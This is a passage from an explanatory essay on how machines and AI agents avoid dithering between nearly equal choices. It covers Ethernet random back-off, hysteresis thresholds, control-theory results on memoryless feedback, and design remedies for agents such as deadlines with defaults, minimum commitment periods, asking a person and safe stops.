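Instead, each computer waits for a random number of time slots. After the first collision it picks 0 or 1, after the second a number from 0 to 3, after the third a number from 0 to 7, and so on, until the range reaches its limit of 0 to 1,023. Two computers that have just collided for the first time have a 1 in 2 chance of colliding on the next try, a 1 in 8 chance of colliding on both of the next two, and a 1 in 64 chance of colliding on all of the next three.

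The computers on the cable need to make different choices, unlike Taylor's players, who need to match. Each computer therefore needs its own random number, because a shared one would make them collide every time.

Random back-off has no guaranteed finishing time. Ethernet stops trying after 16 attempts and reports an error. With only two computers competing, the chance that a first collision leads to this error is about 2 × 10^−32, but heavy traffic makes repeated collisions much more likely. Each computer must also determine from the voltage on the cable whether another is sending, which is a discrete decision about a continuous input.

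### Hysteresis: making it harder to change back

The remedies so far concern a single choice, but many machines choose again several times a second. Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle, and y is its measured distance to the right of the obstacle's centre. With a single threshold at zero, the vehicle aims to pass on the right when y is positive and on the left when y is negative. If y is close to zero, measurement errors of a centimetre or two can make the vehicle alternate between aiming right and aiming left.

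Hysteresis is a switching rule with memory, in which the threshold for leaving an option lies beyond the threshold for entering it. Here, a vehicle that has chosen the left switches to the right only when y is above +0.2 metres. Once it has chosen the right, it switches back only when y is below −0.2 metres. For its first choice it uses the sign of y. The two rules respond differently to the same readings:

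| Reading of y (metres) | One threshold at 0 | Thresholds at +0.2 and −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | left | left |
| +0.01 | right | left |
| −0.01 | left | left |
| +0.03 | right | left |
| +0.21 | right | right |
| +0.18 | right | right |
| −0.15 | left | right |
| −0.22 | left | left |

The first rule changes sides four times, and the second changes only twice, when the vehicle has really moved. If the readings are never off by more than 2 centimetres, the vehicle has to travel at least 36 centimetres sideways between switches.

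This also fixes the car that picked a side 20 times a second from inaccurate readings. With thresholds at 20 centimetres, its first reading determines which side it takes, so it always needs five choices to get clear of the centre instead of an average of nine.

Three boundaries remain. One is y = 0, where the vehicle makes its first choice and an error can send it either way. This does no harm if both sides are clear, because the vehicle then keeps to its choice. The other two are the thresholds for switching sides. A vehicle committed to the left stays there at a reading of +0.199 and crosses over at +0.201. If it hovers at +0.2, errors in the readings determine when it switches, but it can't switch back until it has moved about 40 centimetres.

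A vehicle that switches sides too late, say two metres before the obstacle, may hit it. A designer can forbid switching after some point, which adds another boundary, between switching just in time and not switching at all. Both outcomes are safe if the cut-off is early enough. The other drawback of hysteresis is that the vehicle sometimes stays on the worse side, which here adds at most 40 centimetres of sideways travel.

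An analogue circuit that implements hysteresis is itself a continuous device with two stable states, so an input that stops almost exactly at a threshold can leave it between them, as with any latch. Hysteresis therefore doesn't contradict the proof. It prevents repeated switching, but a single switch can still take too long.

TCAS has rules of this kind. Pilots on parallel approaches used to get several alerts about the same neighbouring aircraft, so the designers tightened the conditions for dropping an alert. When two equipped aircraft have coordinated their advisories, the system also allows only one reversal in response to changes in their paths.

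### Why control theorists want memory

Control theorists have proved that for some tasks, a rule with memory can protect against errors better than any memoryless rule can. A satellite that turns about a single axis shows why. It has to face the Earth, and it can turn either way to do so. If it is facing directly away, both turns are equally long.

Suppose first that the satellite's turning speed depends continuously on its angle. On either side of the target it must turn back, so the speed is positive on one side and negative on the other. The speed must therefore also pass through zero somewhere on the far side of the circle. A satellite at that angle stays there, and one close to it takes a long time to leave, like Buridan's ass. Sanjay Bhat and Dennis Bernstein proved in 2000 that no continuous feedback rule can bring a freely rotating body to a chosen orientation from every starting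 position.

A rule that jumps avoids this stopping point by always turning the shorter way. But suppose the satellite is 179 degrees from the target and a measurement error of two degrees makes it appear to be past 180. It turns back, the error reverses, and it turns again. Errors that always came at the worst moment could hold it there indefinitely, and smaller errors could do the same closer to 180 degrees. In 2006 Ricardo Sanfelice, Andrew Teel and colleagues made the corresponding argument for a vehicle that has to get round an obstacle. Under any memoryless rule, arbitrarily small measurement errors can keep the vehicle from getting past the obstacle.

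With hysteresis, the satellite keeps turning the way it started unless the turn that way appears to be more than 200 degrees. Measurement errors of less than 20 degrees can't make it switch back and forth, even if an adversary chooses them. The designer sets how much error the satellite can tolerate by choosing the gap between the thresholds. A larger gap tolerates more error but makes the satellite take the longer way round more often.

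These theorems are about worst cases. Ordinary random errors rarely keep a satellite at the far side for long, so a memoryless jump may be good enough when no adversary chooses the errors and a short delay is harmless.

### Remedies for AI agents

Engineers can use the same remedies for AI agents, though apart from the robotaxis there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. Suppose a software agent has to decide whether to move a company's database to a new server tonight. Either choice would be fine, but a half-finished move or a series of moves back and forth would be bad.

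Engineers can give the agent **a time limit with a default**. For example, if it hasn't decided by midnight, the database stays where it is. This creates a new boundary between deciding just before midnight and deciding just after. The limit should apply to starting the move, because if it applied to finishing, an agent that started at 11:30 might have to stop halfway. If the agent also records its choice before changing anything, a decision on either side of the boundary leaves a working database. One program should check the time for the whole system. If two computers each check it, one may begin the move while the other cancels it, much as the spacecraft's two synchronizers disagreed.

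For a language model that reasons in writing, the time limit can be a cap on the number of tokens. The cap does little harm when the model is going back and forth between two nearly equal answers. But a long chain of reasoning may also mean that the problem is hard and one answer is much better, and a fixed cap stops the model at the same point in both cases.

**An agent can commit to a choice for a minimum period.** For example, once it starts moving a database to a new server, it doesn't reconsider for six hours. This keeps it from moving the database back and forth, but it should still stop if the new server starts corrupting data. This exception creates a boundary between faults that count as emergencies and faults that don't. The designer can limit the harm from mistakes at that boundary by keeping the old database intact until the new one has passed its checks.

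An agent can ask a person for help whenever its confidence that moving the database is better lies between 40% and 60%. This replaces the single boundary at 50% with two, so an agent at 39.9% leaves the database alone and one at 40.1% asks. If the agent asks unnecessarily, it wastes a few minutes of the person's time. If it doesn't ask, it makes a choice it was already fairly confident about.

Staff can be overwhelmed if many agents ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did when the power failed in San Francisco. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests an hour, and 1,000 cars each normally ask once in 100 hours. The staff then get ten requests an hour and can easily keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once an hour, the queue grows by 980 requests an hour, so each car needs somewhere safe to wait.

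An agent that can't decide can sometimes stop safely. A car can pull over to the kerb, and a software agent can pause with no task half done. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the agent stops and who relies on it. A stopped car is usually safe at the kerb but not in the middle of a junction, and an agent that pauses when it should be watching for intruders leaves the system unguarded.

Adding an option between two others replaces one boundary with two, so the agent may hesitate more often, but it can still be a large improvement because the agent now hesitates between different pairs of options. A car that hesitates between going left and going right around an obstacle drives straight at it. If the car can also brake, it hesitates between going left and braking, or between braking and going right. A mixture of going left and braking is a slow pass on the left or a stop slightly to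 the left, and both are safe.

Suppose the car hesitates at any given boundary once in 100,000 approaches, and a crash is as bad as a million minutes of delay. If the car can only go left or right, hesitation is as bad as ten minutes of delay per approach on average. Now suppose the car can also brake, and hesitating at either new boundary delays it by one minute. The average delay from hesitation falls to 0.00002 minutes. If the car also brakes in 1% of approaches and loses half a minute each time, that adds an average of 0.005 minutes, so nearly all of the remaining delay comes from braking rather than hesitation.

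The gain depends on the one-minute figure. If the car can brake only after it has entered a junction, hesitation at the new boundaries may be almost as dangerous as before. A designer who adds an option should therefore check what happens if the agent carries it out only partway.

### The remedies compared

| Method | Premise given up | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start deciding earlier | None | Older information | A missed deadline, exponentially rare |
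| Reach a safe state, then decide | Fixed deadline | Delay | An occasional very long wait |
| Blend the options | Separate outcomes | The blend may be worse than either option | Choices with no acceptable blend |
| Metastability-containing circuit | Separate outcomes | Larger circuits and longer codes | A result still uncertain between neighbouring values |
| Change signals only when nobody is reading them | Connected inputs | Control over the timing of both sides | Signals from outside, and drifting clocks |
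| Extend the green light | Connected inputs, for the driver | Longer waits on the other road | Cars in the zone when the green reaches its maximum |
| Fixed priority | Dependence on the input, in a tie | The wrong party may have control | Lost messages and people who don't comply |
| Random back-off | Fixed deadline | Repeated attempts | A long run of collisions |
| Hysteresis or minimum commitment | None | Keeping to the worse option for longer | A close first choice, and close cases at each threshold |
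| Time limit with a default | None | Cutting off useful thought | Close cases at the time limit |
| Ask a person | Fixed deadline, if waiting is safe | Staff time | Queues, and late answers |
| Safe stop | Fixed deadline | Lost time, and obstruction | Places where stopping isn't safe |
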